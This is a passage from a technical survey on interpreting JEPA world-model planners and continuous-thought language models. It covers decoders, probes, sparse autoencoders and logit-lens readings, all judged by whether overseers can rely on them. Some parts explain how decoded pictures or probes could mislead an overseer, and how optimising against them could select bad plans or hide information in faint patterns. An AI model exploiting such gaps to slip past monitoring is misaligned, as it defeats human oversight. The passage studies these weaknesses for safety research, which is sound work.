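If the match with real observations matters, a decoder trained only on encodings of camera frames should also work on a JEPA's predicted latents, though less well on later steps of a rollout than on the first. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) bounds the planning error over T steps at roughly T times the one-step error. This bound applies to the quality of the chosen actions, not of decoded pictures, but both get worse as prediction errors accumulate. Guei and colleagues likewise found that MuZero's predictions became less accurate over longer simulations.

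Probes on JEPA latents should recover positions, movements and contact, since these help predict what happens next. They should do badly on details that are unpredictable and affect nothing else.

For continuous thoughts, the results should vary more from model to model. Probes should find intermediate results most reliably where training tied a vector to something written, so StepJEPA should be easier to read than Coconut. In CODI, the clearest content should appear just before the answer, where the student is trained to match the teacher. The same partial result may appear in different vectors in different models. One advantage of continuous thoughts is that an inspector can try converting Coconut's vectors into word probabilities immediately, because they are last hidden states, which the model's output layer normally converts this way. V-JEPA 2 comes without a decoder.

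We can predict less about faithfulness from this comparison. A decoded rollout may show the cup and the gripper correctly even though the planner chose between two movements based on a difference of a few hundredths in energy, spread over thousands of numbers. But the fixed scoring rule should make faithfulness easy to test in a JEPA planner. An experimenter can alter the final latent, recompute its distance to the goal and see whether the ranking of the candidates changes. In a continuous-thought model, the experimenter has to alter a vector and run the rest of the model again, and a changed answer could mean only that the altered vector was unlike any the model had processed in training.

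## Can a JEPA planner's imagined future be turned back into pictures?

A JEPA planner's imagined future can be turned back into pictures, at least approximately, if someone trains a decoder to do it. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA plan with latents alone, but several research groups have added decoders to planners of this kind, and the decoded pictures often look like footage of a robot at work. It is much less certain that the pictures show the information the robot's movement depended on.

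### Adding a decoder to a finished planner

Researchers usually train the decoder last:

1. They freeze the encoder, E, so that training the decoder cannot change the latents.
2. They encode a real frame, x, as z = E(x).
3. The decoder, D, turns z into a picture, D(z).
4. The training program compares D(z) with x pixel by pixel and adjusts D to reduce the difference.
5. Once D can redraw real frames, the researchers give it a predicted latent, ẑ, and look at D(ẑ).

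Training needs only unlabelled video. It never includes a predicted latent, although predicted latents are what an inspector wants to see.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* fully specifies a decoder for V-JEPA 2. A linear layer reduces the 1,408 numbers in each cell of the latent to 1,024. Twelve transformer blocks then work on a 32 by 32 grid, where each position stands for a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. Each cell of the latent covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the decoder produces four patches per cell. Training minimised the L1 distance between decoded and real pixels over 100 passes through the Droid recordings.

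These dimensions imply about 150 million parameters, half as many as V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor. A network of that size can learn a lot about what robot labs look like, which helps it draw convincing pictures but also makes them harder to trust.

For a maze-navigation planner, the same researchers trained a much smaller network that outputs only the agent's two coordinates, which they plotted on a map. This network can put the agent in the wrong place, but it can't add an object that isn't there.

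### What decoded rollouts show

V-JEPA 2-AC's developers used a decoder to compare two rollouts with the same arm movements, one with the gripper closed around a cup and one with it open. In the decoded pictures, the cup moves with the closed gripper but stays in place when the gripper is open. With the gripper closed, the cup ends up slightly lower than in the real recording, a sign of accumulating error. The same decoder produced both sets of pictures, so the difference must come from the predicted latents. The decoder could still have exaggerated that difference, since a closed gripper in its training data often holds something.

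Zholus and colleagues decoded rollouts from RoboJEPA predictors with 0.3, 2 and 8 billion parameters. Each predictor received a starting frame and a sequence of actions, and the same decoder produced all the pictures. The larger predictors followed the real video more closely and kept objects recognisable. In a simulated kitchen filmed by two cameras, they also kept the two views consistent for longer during a one-minute rollout. Only larger predictors clearly showed the gripper making contact with objects and soft objects folding, while smaller ones blurred these events. Zholus and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, but the measured errors in the latents also fell as the predictors grew.

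A rollout of a given action sequence shows how well the predictor works, but it doesn't show a plan. The decoded sub-goals in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* come closer to showing one, because each is a state that the planner's search selected for the arm to reach next. The paper prints them beside photographs of what the robot then did, including some failed attempts.

In that planner, a sharp picture did not reliably indicate a good plan. The researchers varied how many numbers describe a macro-action, the learned code for a series of small movements. With fewer numbers, the predictions were less accurate and the pictures blurrier, but the pictures often still showed which way the arm would move and whether it would touch the object. With more than about four, the planner tended to choose sub-goals that were harder for the low-level search to reach. An overseer could see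 a clear, sensible picture of such a sub-goal and not notice that the robot was unlikely to reach it.

A decoder can also redraw scenes accurately from the latents of a model that plans badly. Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, trained small decoders on frozen LeWorldModel latents in three simulated environments: two connected rooms, a grid world with characters and water hazards, and a table where an arm moves a cube. The decoders redrew test frames more accurately as training went on. But when LeWorldModel planned in the same environments, it reached the nearest goals in only 20%, 10% and 34% of trials, and the farthest in none. The tasks were deliberately long, so these results are weak evidence of how well LeWorldModel plans on easier ones. The decoders also redrew only real frames, so their accuracy is evidence about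 the encoder and not about rollouts.

### Objects that vanish or appear in the wrong place

In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (October 2026), Hegde, Popov and colleagues trained LeWAM, a JEPA whose single predictor both forecasts and proposes actions. They deliberately added objects that had nothing to do with the task. In one task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block while a painted dot and a bar move around the picture. In another, a simulated arm lifts an object while two larger grey boxes wobble nearby.

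After training, the researchers froze LeWAM and trained a plain convolutional decoder on its latents. They gave the model three real frames and the recorded actions, then decoded the next five frames it predicted. In the pushing task, the decoded pictures showed the block in the right place but blurred its rotation. The decoded versions of the three real frames were blurred too, so the predictor can't have been the only cause. The dot and the bar almost completely disappeared from the predicted frames.

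In the lifting task, the grey boxes were missing or in the wrong place. Hegde and colleagues suspect that the decoder hallucinated the misplaced ones, and their linear probes support this. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reading and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the probes scored 0.42 for the arm and the object in this task but 0 for the boxes. A decoder can learn that every training picture contains grey boxes and draw some even if the latent doesn't encode their positions.

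An overseer watching this rollout would see a gripper and a box drawn in the same style, and couldn't tell from the pictures that the gripper's position comes from the latent and the box's doesn't. If a distractor is missing from the pictures, the overseer also couldn't use them to predict that it would later get in the robot's way.

Training a model from the start to reconstruct its input keeps such objects in the latent. Hegde and colleagues built a model of this kind for comparison, and across six tasks its latents scored 0.73 for the distractors, compared with 0 for LeWAM's. The two scored about the same for the robot and the objects that mattered (0.78 and 0.80). The reconstructing model's policy did slightly worse than one trained without any world model, which Hegde and colleagues attribute to the capacity it used on pixels. A developer who wants more complete pictures might therefore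 have to accept slightly worse performance.

### Blurry decoders and sharp ones

When the latent leaves a detail open, what a decoder draws depends on its training. Suppose a white box on a dark floor is equally likely to be in any of three separate places, and the latent doesn't indicate which. For a pixel in one of those places, a regression decoder outputs a single best guess, a brightness p between 0 (dark) and 1 (white).

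- Under squared error, the expected loss is ⅓(1 − p)² + ⅔p², which is lowest at p = ⅓.
- Under L1 error, it is ⅓(1 − p) + ⅔p = ⅓ + ⅓p, which is lowest at p = 0.

A diffusion decoder instead starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains, so it can produce a different picture each time from the same latent.

| Decoder | What it draws |
|---|---|
| Regression with squared error | three faint boxes |
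| Regression with L1 error | an empty floor |
| Diffusion | one sharp box, in a different place from run to run |

Only the faint boxes show that the position is uncertain. The L1 decoder leaves the box out because each place is more likely to be empty than not. If the box had a 60% chance of being in one place, the L1 decoder would draw it there at full brightness, with no sign of the 40% chance that it is elsewhere. The V-JEPA 2 decoder described above uses the same L1 loss, so a small object may be missing from one of its pictures because the latent leaves its position uncertain, rather than because the planner predicts it will be gone.

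RoboJEPA's decoder is a diffusion model that has to fill in some of the video itself. The encoder processes only every fourth frame, while the decoder produces all of them. From five predicted latents a second, the decoder generates 20 frames a second, so three out of every four frames have no predicted latent of their own. Zholus and colleagues chose a generative model for this reason, and say that it "also imagines unseen motion". That works for comparing predictors by eye, which is their purpose. But if a finger seems to brush the cup between two predicted latents, the decoder may have added the contact.

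The smaller RoboJEPA predictors still gave blurred contacts, so a diffusion decoder doesn't always hide a bad prediction. An overseer can also run the decoder several times on one latent with different starting noise. The latent doesn't determine details that change between runs, but details that stay the same could come from either the latent or a pattern the decoder learned in training, such as always drawing a table under a robot.

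### Predicted latents are unfamiliar inputs

A decoder learns from the latents of real frames, but a predicted latent may not match the encoding of any possible frame. When two futures are equally likely, a predictor that outputs only one latent tends to output one between the latents of those futures. The decoder wasn't trained on such mixtures, so it may produce an image of either future, a blend of both, or something else.

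A search can make this worse. In experiments by Hegde and colleagues, planners that searched over raw actions succeeded in only 3% to 8% of trials with every model tested. LeWAM's own policy completed 94% of the lifting trials without search. Hegde and colleagues conclude that the search exploited errors in the predictor, which had learned from only about 200 demonstrations per task.

The winning rollout in such a search ends close to the goal's latent, so a decoder would probably show the task completed even though the real robot failed. That picture could be faithful to what the energy was computed from and still be wrong about the world. An overseer needs a faithful picture to understand why the robot chose a movement, but an accurate one to know what will happen.

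The decoder could also be trained on predicted latents, each paired with the frame that actually followed. This would make the pictures more accurate but could make them less faithful to the planner's predictions. If the predictor always placed the cup a centimetre too low, the decoder would learn to draw it a centimetre higher, hiding from the overseer the error that was misleading the planner.

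A safer approach is to keep the search near familiar actions. The hierarchical planner records the last 4,096 macro-actions from training and limits each number in a sampled macro-action to the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of its recorded values. Hegde and colleagues instead search over the random noise that LeWAM's policy turns into actions, so that every candidate resembles something a demonstrator might do. Both methods aim to improve planning, but they should also produce latents that are easier to decode.

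### The planner does not use the picture

In both the hierarchical planner and RoboJEPA, the decoder only makes pictures for people, and deleting it would not change how the robot moves. An accurate picture, like an accurate probe, can therefore show details that had no effect on the planner's choice. It can also miss details that did, because the small differences in energy that determine which movement the planner chooses may be invisible to a person.

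Unlike a JEPA, Dreamer, an older type of world model, learns by reconstructing images. In the comparison by Hegde and colleagues, its planner decoded every candidate rollout and scored it by the pixel error between the decoded picture and a picture of the goal. The decoded picture was therefore part of the decision, and an overseer could recompute the score from it. But pixel error can depend on slight shading across the whole image that a person would overlook.

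Keeping the decoded picture out of the decision also has an advantage. Neither training nor planning rewards a JEPA planner for latents that decode into harmless-looking scenes, just as the simplest kind of reasoning training doesn't reward a chain of thought for how it looks. A developer who began to reject plans because of their decoded pictures would lose some of this protection, because a search over thousands of candidates could then select a bad plan that happened to produce an acceptable picture.

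### Showing the nearest real frame

An inspector can avoid drawing anything by looking up a photograph. This requires a library of real frames with their latents. For a predicted latent ẑ, the program shows the frame x that minimises

‖ẑ − E(x)‖₁

Every pixel then comes from a camera, and a large distance indicates that nothing in the library resembles the prediction. The planners in V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA use the same distance to compare a prediction with the goal.

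*UniJEPA* describes a simple use of this method. Its model predicts how an image's latent would change if someone altered the image's brightness or colour, and the stored images nearest to the prediction show the expected change. The paper gives no success rate and describes the test only for these changes, not for robot movements.

Barbeau and colleagues measured accuracy on a similar test. Their model, LAGO, reads an instruction such as "put the black bowl on the plate" and predicts the latent of the finished task. The researchers compared this latent with those of about nine real frames from the same scene, which showed various tasks completed or half completed. With the original instructions, the nearest frame was always the right one. With reworded instructions it was right 79.2% of the time, and with the most heavily reworded ones 56.9%, compared with about 12% for guessing. A larger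 version, also trained on many more videos with instructions, reached 94.6% overall. If the researchers had decoded the latents into pictures instead, they would have had to judge by eye whether the bowl was on the plate.

Choosing among nine frames is much easier than finding a match for an arbitrary future. A library can only contain events that somebody has filmed, so it may have no frame of the accident an overseer most needs to foresee. The nearest frame may also match the background, which fills most of the latent, but show a fingertip in a different position. Frames contain details that the latent doesn't determine. If the encoder discards the colour of a light, the nearest frame will still show it as red or green. Showing the ten nearest frames would help, because an overseer could disregard whatever varied among them.

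### How to test whether a picture is faithful

One test sends the picture back through the encoder. For each candidate, an experimenter computes two energies:

- e = ‖ẑ − z_g‖₁, from the predicted latent
- e′ = ‖E(D(ẑ)) − z_g‖₁, from the decoded and re-encoded picture

Suppose movement A has an energy of 0.410 and movement B 0.415, so the planner prefers A. If the re-encoded pictures give 0.46 for A and 0.45 for B, the pictures have lost the information that made the planner prefer A. A ranking that stays the same across thousands of candidates would show that the pictures keep this information. The experimenter should also decode and re-encode real frames to measure how much of any change comes from the decoder alone.

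This round trip is better at detecting what the decoder leaves out than what it makes up. If the decoder adds a box and the encoder ignores boxes, the re-encoded latent is the same as it would be without the box, so the test misses the mistake. A good result also doesn't guarantee that a person could see the relevant difference, since the encoder may pick up pixel patterns that people don't notice. Training the decoder to pass the test would make this second problem more likely, because the decoder could learn to store information in faint patterns.

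To find out which parts of a picture matter, the experimenter has to change the latent. One way is to take two real frames that differ only in the cup's position and copy the cells around the cup from one frame's latent to the other's. The experimenter makes the same kind of change in a predicted latent, decodes the result and ranks the candidates again.

| | The ranking changes | The ranking stays the same |
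|---|---|---|
| **The picture changes** | it shows something that affects the choice | it shows something that doesn't affect this choice |
| **The picture stays the same** | it leaves out something that affects the choice | the edit did nothing that either test can detect |

The bottom left result would worry an overseer most. The edits need care. Copying a few cells may not move the cup cleanly, because a cell can also hold information about other parts of the frame.

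The hierarchical planner makes it possible to test decoded pictures on a real robot. Its low-level search works towards a target latent, which can also come from a photograph. When the researchers supplied a photograph of the gripper at the object as a sub-goal, the planner placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 80%, compared with 70% and 60% when it predicted its own sub-goals. An experimenter could decode a predicted sub-goal into a picture, encode that picture and give the resulting latent to the low-level search. If the robot still succeeded about as often, the picture would contain the information the search needed.

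None of these studies appears to have run any of the three tests. The researchers used their decoders to illustrate the results and judged the pictures by eye. The comparison of open and closed grippers in V-JEPA 2-AC comes closest to an edit. The researchers changed an action and looked at the resulting picture, but didn't check it against the energies. Zholus and colleagues have released RoboJEPA's weights, training code and robot code, so an outside group could now run the round trip and the edits on the largest JEPA planner.

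## What can probes, sparse features and language readouts find in JEPA latents?

A decoded picture shows a whole scene, including details that may come from the decoder rather than the latent. A probe estimates one chosen quantity, such as the position of a cup, which researchers can compare with the true value. Sparse autoencoders and language models can turn up things that nobody thought to look for, but their outputs are harder to check. Researchers have tried all of these tools on JEPA latents, but mostly on the latents of real camera frames, whereas a plan consists of predicted latents.

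### What a successful probe proves

The simplest probe is linear. It estimates a property y, such as the cup's position along the table, from a latent z:

ŷ = w·z + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in the latent, and b is a constant. Researchers freeze the encoder, collect latents paired with the true values of y, which often come from a simulator, and choose the w and b that give the smallest errors. They then test the probe on latents it wasn't trained on. A nonlinear probe replaces the formula with a small neural network. If only the nonlinear probe works, the latent encodes the property nonlinearly.

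Success proves that the latent contains information about the property, or about something that usually goes with it, but not that the planner uses it. Suppose a probe reads the cup's position perfectly from one direction in the latent, and a planner scores two movements by their squared distance from the goal's latent:

| Movement | Distance in the cup's direction | Distance in all other directions | Energy |
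|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74 |

The probe correctly shows that A brings the cup closer to its goal. The planner picks B because the rest of B's latent matches the goal latent better. An overseer who relied on the probe would have expected A.

### Physical quantities in LeWorldModel

Maes and colleagues trained probes on LeWorldModel's latents in several simulated environments, including one where an agent pushes a T-shaped block. They compared LeWorldModel with DINO-WM and with PLDM, an earlier JEPA that also learns its encoder and predictor together but needs a seven-term loss. Each cell gives the correlation between the probe's readings and the true values, first for a linear probe and then for a nonlinear one.

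| Property | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | 0.974 / 0.998 | 0.955 / 0.993 | 0.977 / 0.999 |
| Block's position | 0.986 / 0.999 | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.999 |
| Block's angle | 0.902 / 0.990 | 0.745 / 0.972 | 0.979 / 0.995 |

PLDM's latents contain the block's angle, but a linear probe recovers it poorly. Correlation can also overstate a probe's accuracy, because it ignores a wrong scale or a constant offset. For the agent's position, DINO-WM's linear probe had about the same correlation as LeWorldModel's but 36 times the mean squared error.

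The results were less even for a simulated arm that moves a cube. These are the correlations for nonlinear probes:

| Property | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube's position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Gripper's position | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Speed of the arm's joints | 0.386 | 0.536 | 0.852 |
| Gripper's rotation | 0.213 | 0.117 | 0.917 |
| Cube's rotation | 0.164 | 0.106 | 0.304 |

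LeWorldModel's latents encode position almost perfectly but barely encode rotation. Its decoded rollouts also lose the gripper's angle, so two different methods give similar results. DINO-WM's latents encode rotation and speed better, perhaps because they are much larger and its image encoder was trained on about 124 million images.

DINO-WM's score for speed is suspicious, though, because the model encodes single images, which show no motion. Its probe probably estimates speed from the arm's posture. A script generated the training movements, so the arm may usually pass through a given posture at a similar speed. Such a probe could fail when the arm moves in an unusual way.

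Good probe scores did not guarantee good planning. In a simple environment where a dot must pass through a door into another room, linear probes read the dot's position with a correlation of 0.996 from both LeWorldModel and PLDM, and 0.824 from DINO-WM. Yet LeWorldModel planned worse than both other models. Maes and colleagues suspect that the predictor or the planning procedure was at fault, since the encoder evidently retained the dot's position.

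A model can also reach more goals despite slightly lower probe scores. *LeWAM* reports that linear probes recover the T-shaped block's state slightly less well from LeWAM's latents than from LeWorldModel's (0.90 against 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but LeWAM reached more goals in all ten environments tested, averaging 93.5% against 50.9%. LeWAM also searches differently, so the latents may not explain the gap. A very low score is more informative. Without the anti-collapse penalty, probes of LeWorldModel's latents scored 0.00 on every property reported for the pushing task.

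### Surprise at impossible events

Maes and colleagues also tested whether LeWorldModel's predictions respect basic physics. They borrowed a method from developmental psychology, in which researchers use infants' reactions to impossible events to infer what the infants expect. For a model, surprise is the distance between the predicted latent and the latent of the observed frame.

The test used three recordings in each of three environments: an ordinary one, one in which an object suddenly changes colour, and one in which objects jump to random places. The jumps raised LeWorldModel's surprise significantly in all three environments (p < 0.01), but the colour changes did so in none. PLDM and DINO-WM reacted to both kinds of event in two environments, but neither reacted reliably to either in the cube environment.

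An overseer could use surprise as an alarm without needing labels or a decoder. However, surprise can be computed only after the event, since it requires the real frame, and it doesn't reveal what the model had expected. LeWorldModel's alarm might also miss a traffic light turning red. The test doesn't show whether the encoder discards colour or whether a colour change just moves the latent too little to stand out. A probe for colour could distinguish between these explanations.

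### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to choose in advance which property a probe will predict, whereas a sparse autoencoder first splits latents into many features, which researchers then try to name.

Reading the numbers in a latent one at a time seldom works, because a network can store more features than it has numbers by letting them overlap. Two numbers can hold three features, each as a different direction in the plane, as long as few of them occur together. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It expands the latent into a much longer list, sets all but a few entries to zero, and rebuilds the latent from what is left:

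- f = Top₃₂(ReLU(W₁z + b₁))
- z ≈ W₂f + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and Top₃₂ keeps the 32 largest. Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt latent as close as possible to the original. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of f is the amount of that feature in the latent.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) applied the method to V-JEPA 2's 300-million-parameter encoder. It used 5,000 eight-second clips from Ego4D, a collection of videos filmed with wearable cameras. In half the clips, an object physically changes, for instance in shape or texture. The autoencoder expanded the 1,024 numbers for each patch of video to 16,384 features, of which about 1,160 were active somewhere in an average clip. The latents rebuilt from the autoencoder's features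 lost 29% of the variance, a substantial share.

A linear classifier that used the features to judge whether a clip contained a change had an AUROC of 0.751 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking), compared with 0.702 for a classifier that used the original latents. The autoencoder computes the features from the latents alone, so it can't have added information about the clip, though it may have made the information easier for a linear classifier to use. But the two classifiers also differed in how they were built and trained, and the result comes from a single split of the data.

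To find features worth naming, Tjitrahardja ranked them by how much more active they were within about half a second of the start of a change than in the rest of the clip. Each of the top ten was then reviewed in five clips where it peaked near that moment, and a description was accepted only if the same visible pattern recurred across the clips. Five features met this test. The clearest was active when a hand moved an object or shifted its grip on it. The other four involved a hand approaching an object, a hand applying force, a held tool moving downwards, and general handling of nearby objects.

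The other five features remained ambiguous. Ten more features were unusually inactive around the change, and the only pattern they shared was that the person was continuing some activity. The features also did not mark when a change began, since the correlation between a feature's peak and the annotated moment never exceeded 0.15.

Even the five successes are tentative. People in first-person videos mostly change things with their hands, so five clips chosen for a peak near a change would probably show hands regardless of what the feature responded to. A stricter review would include clips where the feature is active far from any change, and clips with the same hand movement where it is inactive. Tjitrahardja acknowledges that such a small review may miss some of what a feature responds to. It covered 20 of the 16,384 features, all from real video, not from a planner's predictions.

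### Turning latents into symbols

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, reduces V-JEPA 2's latents to a much smaller vocabulary. The method, vector quantisation, learns a codebook of eight reference vectors, e₁ to e₈, and replaces each latent vector with the number of the nearest one:

s = the k for which ‖z − eₖ‖ is smallest

The encoder stays frozen and the codebook learns without labels, so Liu argues that any difference in symbols between two kinds of video must come from the encoder.

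Liu compared categories of human action that differ in the angle of the grasp, the shape of the object or the timing of the movement. The symbols differed significantly in all three comparisons (p < 0.0001), but the effects were small. A symbol carried between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about the category. For two equally common categories, this is as informative as a yes-or-no signal that is correct 61% to 70% of the time. The differences also can't be attributed to grasp, shape or timing, because the categories differ in many other ways, such as their setting. Liu leaves experiments that vary a single physical property for later work.

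Liu takes the small effects to mean that V-JEPA 2 represents different actions in much the same way, with only gradual differences between them, and regards this as a sign that the model has learned the physics the actions share. The coarse code is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. The codebook used only five of its eight symbols, and the latents evidently contain far more information about actions than it captures, since Alrasheed and colleagues' probes of a V-JEPA 2 encoder distinguished 174 kinds of action with about 70% accuracy.

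On its own, a JEPA has no way to turn its latents back into something people can inspect, so Liu calls the difficulty of interpreting one "a necessary consequence of the architecture". This explains why reading a JEPA takes extra work, but not how well that work can succeed. LeWorldModel has no built-in readout either, yet a weighted sum of the numbers in its latents recovers a block's position almost perfectly.

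### Forecasts and descriptions in words

A probe trained on V-JEPA 2's latents predicts what a person in a kitchen will do next. The test, Epic-Kitchens-100, has 100 hours of first-person cooking video and 3,568 possible actions, each a verb with a noun, such as "wash sink". The video stops one second before the action starts, and the probe lists its five best guesses. The correct action was among them 39.7% of the time, averaged over kinds of action so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The best earlier system, which used a language model with 8 billion parameters, reached 27.6%. The probe's performance fell sharply at gaps of two, four and ten seconds, as one would expect, since a cook could do many different things.

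These forecasts might look like a readout of V-JEPA 2's predicted future. The probe received both the encoder's latents of the video so far and the predictor's latent for one second ahead, so the developers also tried each alone:

| What the probe receives | Correct action among five guesses |
|---|---|
| Latents of the video so far | 39.1% |
| Predicted latent | 20.2% |
| Both | 39.7% |

Nearly all of the performance came from the video so far. The probe had four transformer layers, enough to learn on its own that people who have opened a tap often wash something. It therefore largely infers its forecast from the present, so the forecast tells us little about what the predictor computed. The predicted latent still contains some information, since 20.2% is far above chance with so many possible actions.

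The developers also connected the encoder to Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A small network converts the latents for each frame into 288 vectors, which the language model takes as input alongside its ordinary tokens. After training on 88.5 million images and videos paired with text, the combined system answered questions about videos in English. It beat the best earlier system of its size on five of seven tests, including one on memory, physics and meaning, where it scored 84.0% against 82.7%.

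A fluent answer is weak evidence of what the latent encodes, because a language model can write that a cup is on a table just because cups usually are. Liu calls this the attribution problem. When an encoder and a trained language model work well together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

Another experiment by the developers partly addresses this objection. They connected four frozen encoders to the same 7-billion-parameter language model and trained each combination on the same data, so score differences should come mainly from the encoders. On a test that uses pairs of nearly identical videos to rule out guessing from words or appearance, V-JEPA 2 scored 31.1%, and three image encoders scored between 22.4% and 26.7%. On the test of memory, physics and meaning, V-JEPA 2 and two of the image encoders each scored about 72%. Answers on the paired-video test are therefore better evidence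 of what V-JEPA 2's latents contain than answers on the other test.

An overseer could check a description that mentions a cup by replacing the latents with those from a video of an empty table. If the system still mentions a cup, that detail came from the language model. JEPA-Reasoner's Talker passed a similar test. The encoder should also stay frozen. Training it together with the language model raised V-JEPA 2's average score from 52.3 to 54.4, but the descriptions then apply to the altered encoder, not the one a planner uses.

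### From real frames to predictions

| Readout | Latents it reads |
|---|---|
| Probes on LeWorldModel and LeWAM | real frames |
| LeWorldModel's surprise | predictions, compared with real frames |
| Sparse features | real video |
| Discrete symbols | real video |
| Kitchen forecasts | real video and a prediction |
| Answers from the language model | real video |

Reading a real frame's latent shows what the encoder has kept about the present, which an overseer could often see on the camera anyway. An overseer can inspect a plan only by reading predicted latents. Even the kitchen forecasts don't show a plan, because they predict what a person will do and involve no planner.

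*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) shows how much the two kinds of reading can differ. Working with LeWorldModel and the T-shaped block, Resani and Shi ran the simulator forward twice from one saved state, once with an action a and once with no movement, keeping everything else identical. The difference between the two latents, Δz, is the effect of the action. The model's predicted effect, Δẑ, is the difference between the latents it predicts for those two runs.

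A linear probe was then fitted to convert an effect in the latent into the distance and direction the block moved. Its error was 6.0 to 9.5 pixels on true effects. On predicted effects, it did no better than assuming that the block stayed still; in one run, its error was 13.0 pixels, compared with 12.6 for that assumption. The encoder recorded how the block moved, but the predictor had not learned to forecast it. An overseer who tested the probe only on real frames would have trusted its readings of predictions that contained almost no information about the block's movement.

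### What training on interventions adds

Those figures come from a model that Resani and Shi had already trained to predict effects. Ordinary JEPA training rewards a correct forecast of what happened next, whether or not the action caused it. Do-JEPA adds a penalty on errors in the predicted effect:

L_effect = ‖Δẑ − Δz‖²

For comparison, they trained a second model on the same pairs of rollouts as ordinary examples, without comparing the two halves of a pair. The new penalty lowered the error in predicted effects by 28.4% in the latent space, but by only 8.2% in pixels. Training on movements from expert demonstrations worked much better, with a pixel error of 10 to 12, against 19.7 for assuming no movement. The penalty accounted for a 13.5% reduction in that case.

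The gap between the two measurements matters for a planner that minimises distance in latent space. In a simulated task where a robot finger pushes a block, Resani and Shi found that two directions in a 192-dimensional latent accounted for about 99.8% of the error in the physical quantities read out from it. If every direction contributed equally to the distance, those two would make up about 1% of it.

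With a different encoder, linear probes located the T-shaped block to within 4.9 pixels, compared with 113 for a trivial guess. But a decorative pattern in the image border changed the latents about three times as much as one step of movement did. If the goal image and the camera's view had different borders, much of the energy could come from the border pattern, which no action can change.

Better predictions of effects did not produce better plans. When Resani and Shi retrained all of LeWorldModel with the new penalty, its planning success fell from 94% to 54%. The comparison model fell to 58%, so most of the decline came from the retraining rather than the penalty. They avoided the decline by freezing the model and training a small correction to its predictions, with safeguards that kept its rollouts close to the original ones. Over 600 trials, the corrected planner's success rate was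 within three percentage points of the original's.

In small artificial worlds, Do-JEPA also gives the model parts that people can inspect. One world has four objects in a ring, each of which can disturb the next, and three irrelevant variables. The latent has a separate block of numbers for each, and a "mask" indicates which one the action changes first. When training only required the mask to select a single variable, it selected an irrelevant one in every test. The model could still shift the effect to the right object in a later step, so the mistake did not show up clearly in prediction error. The mask was easy to read, but it would have misled an overseer about what the action did. After training that compared the paired rollouts object by object, the mask was right 99.95% of the time, and a second set of readable switches recovered the ring exactly.

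This worked only when the model received frames often enough. If A pushes B and B then pushes C between one frame and the next, the result looks the same as A pushing both. V-JEPA 2-AC's frames are a quarter of a second apart, and a push can travel through several touching objects in that time. The method also needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, so it can't be applied directly to recordings of real robots.

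### Editing a latent

Resani and Shi change the action and examine the prediction. A test of faithfulness has to change the latent itself, and probes and sparse features both suggest how:

- **With a linear probe:** z′ = z + αw/‖w‖² changes the probe's reading by exactly α, for instance from a cup at 10 cm to a cup at 12 cm.
- **With a sparse feature:** z′ = z − fⱼdⱼ removes feature j, where fⱼ is its amount and dⱼ its column of W₂. The experimenter should subtract only this term. Replacing the whole latent with the rebuilt version would also discard the 29% of the variance that Tjitrahardja's autoencoder missed, which could change the planner's choice on its own.

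The direction a probe uses to read the cup's position may not be the direction in which the latent moves when a real cup moves, because the probe's weights also cancel out other things that vary with the cup. Editing the latent along the probe's direction could therefore produce a latent that matches no possible scene.

A better edit would take two scenes that differ only in the cup's position, compute the difference between their latents, and add it to the predicted latent. Resani and Shi's simulator already produces pairs from a shared starting state, so it could supply these scenes with little extra work.

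## What can the same tools find in continuous-thought language models?

Researchers have read and edited the vectors of Coconut and CODI much more thoroughly than the predicted latents of any JEPA planner. On short arithmetic problems, they can often recover the intermediate results from the vectors, and changing the vectors changes many answers. On some other tasks, the models barely use the vectors, and researchers get similar readings from models that have no continuous thoughts.

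### Reading a vector through the vocabulary

A method called the logit lens runs a continuous thought through the model's output layer, without letting the result affect the model. For a vector h, it computes

p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here norm rescales h, U holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the ones the model would most likely have written at that point. The logit lens needs no training, so unlike a probe, it can't have learned to solve the problem itself.

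Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, give an example. Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long does she spend? The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. A Coconut model built on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, answered correctly. These numbers from the solution appeared among the top three readings at each position:

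| Position | Numbers from the solution | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 10 | second and third |
| 2 | 30 | first |
| 3 | none | |
| 4 | 5 and 8 | second and third |
| 5 | 40 | first |
| 6 | 30 | second |
| 7 | 70 | first |

The model seems to gather the numbers for each multiplication and then record the result. CODI's vectors usually show only the results. In a problem about buying 2 yogurts a day for 30 days at $5 for four, a CODI model's first vector could be read as 60 and its third as 15, and the answer was 75. It is somewhat surprising that the first vector is already readable, because CODI's training matches the written reasoning only just before the answer.

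The logit lens shows one token at a time, so it can miss an idea that takes several tokens to write. It can also miss an idea that the vector stores in a direction unrelated to any word. Even decimals are hard to read this way, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe had to count a reading of 5 as a match for 0.5.

### How often the written solution appears

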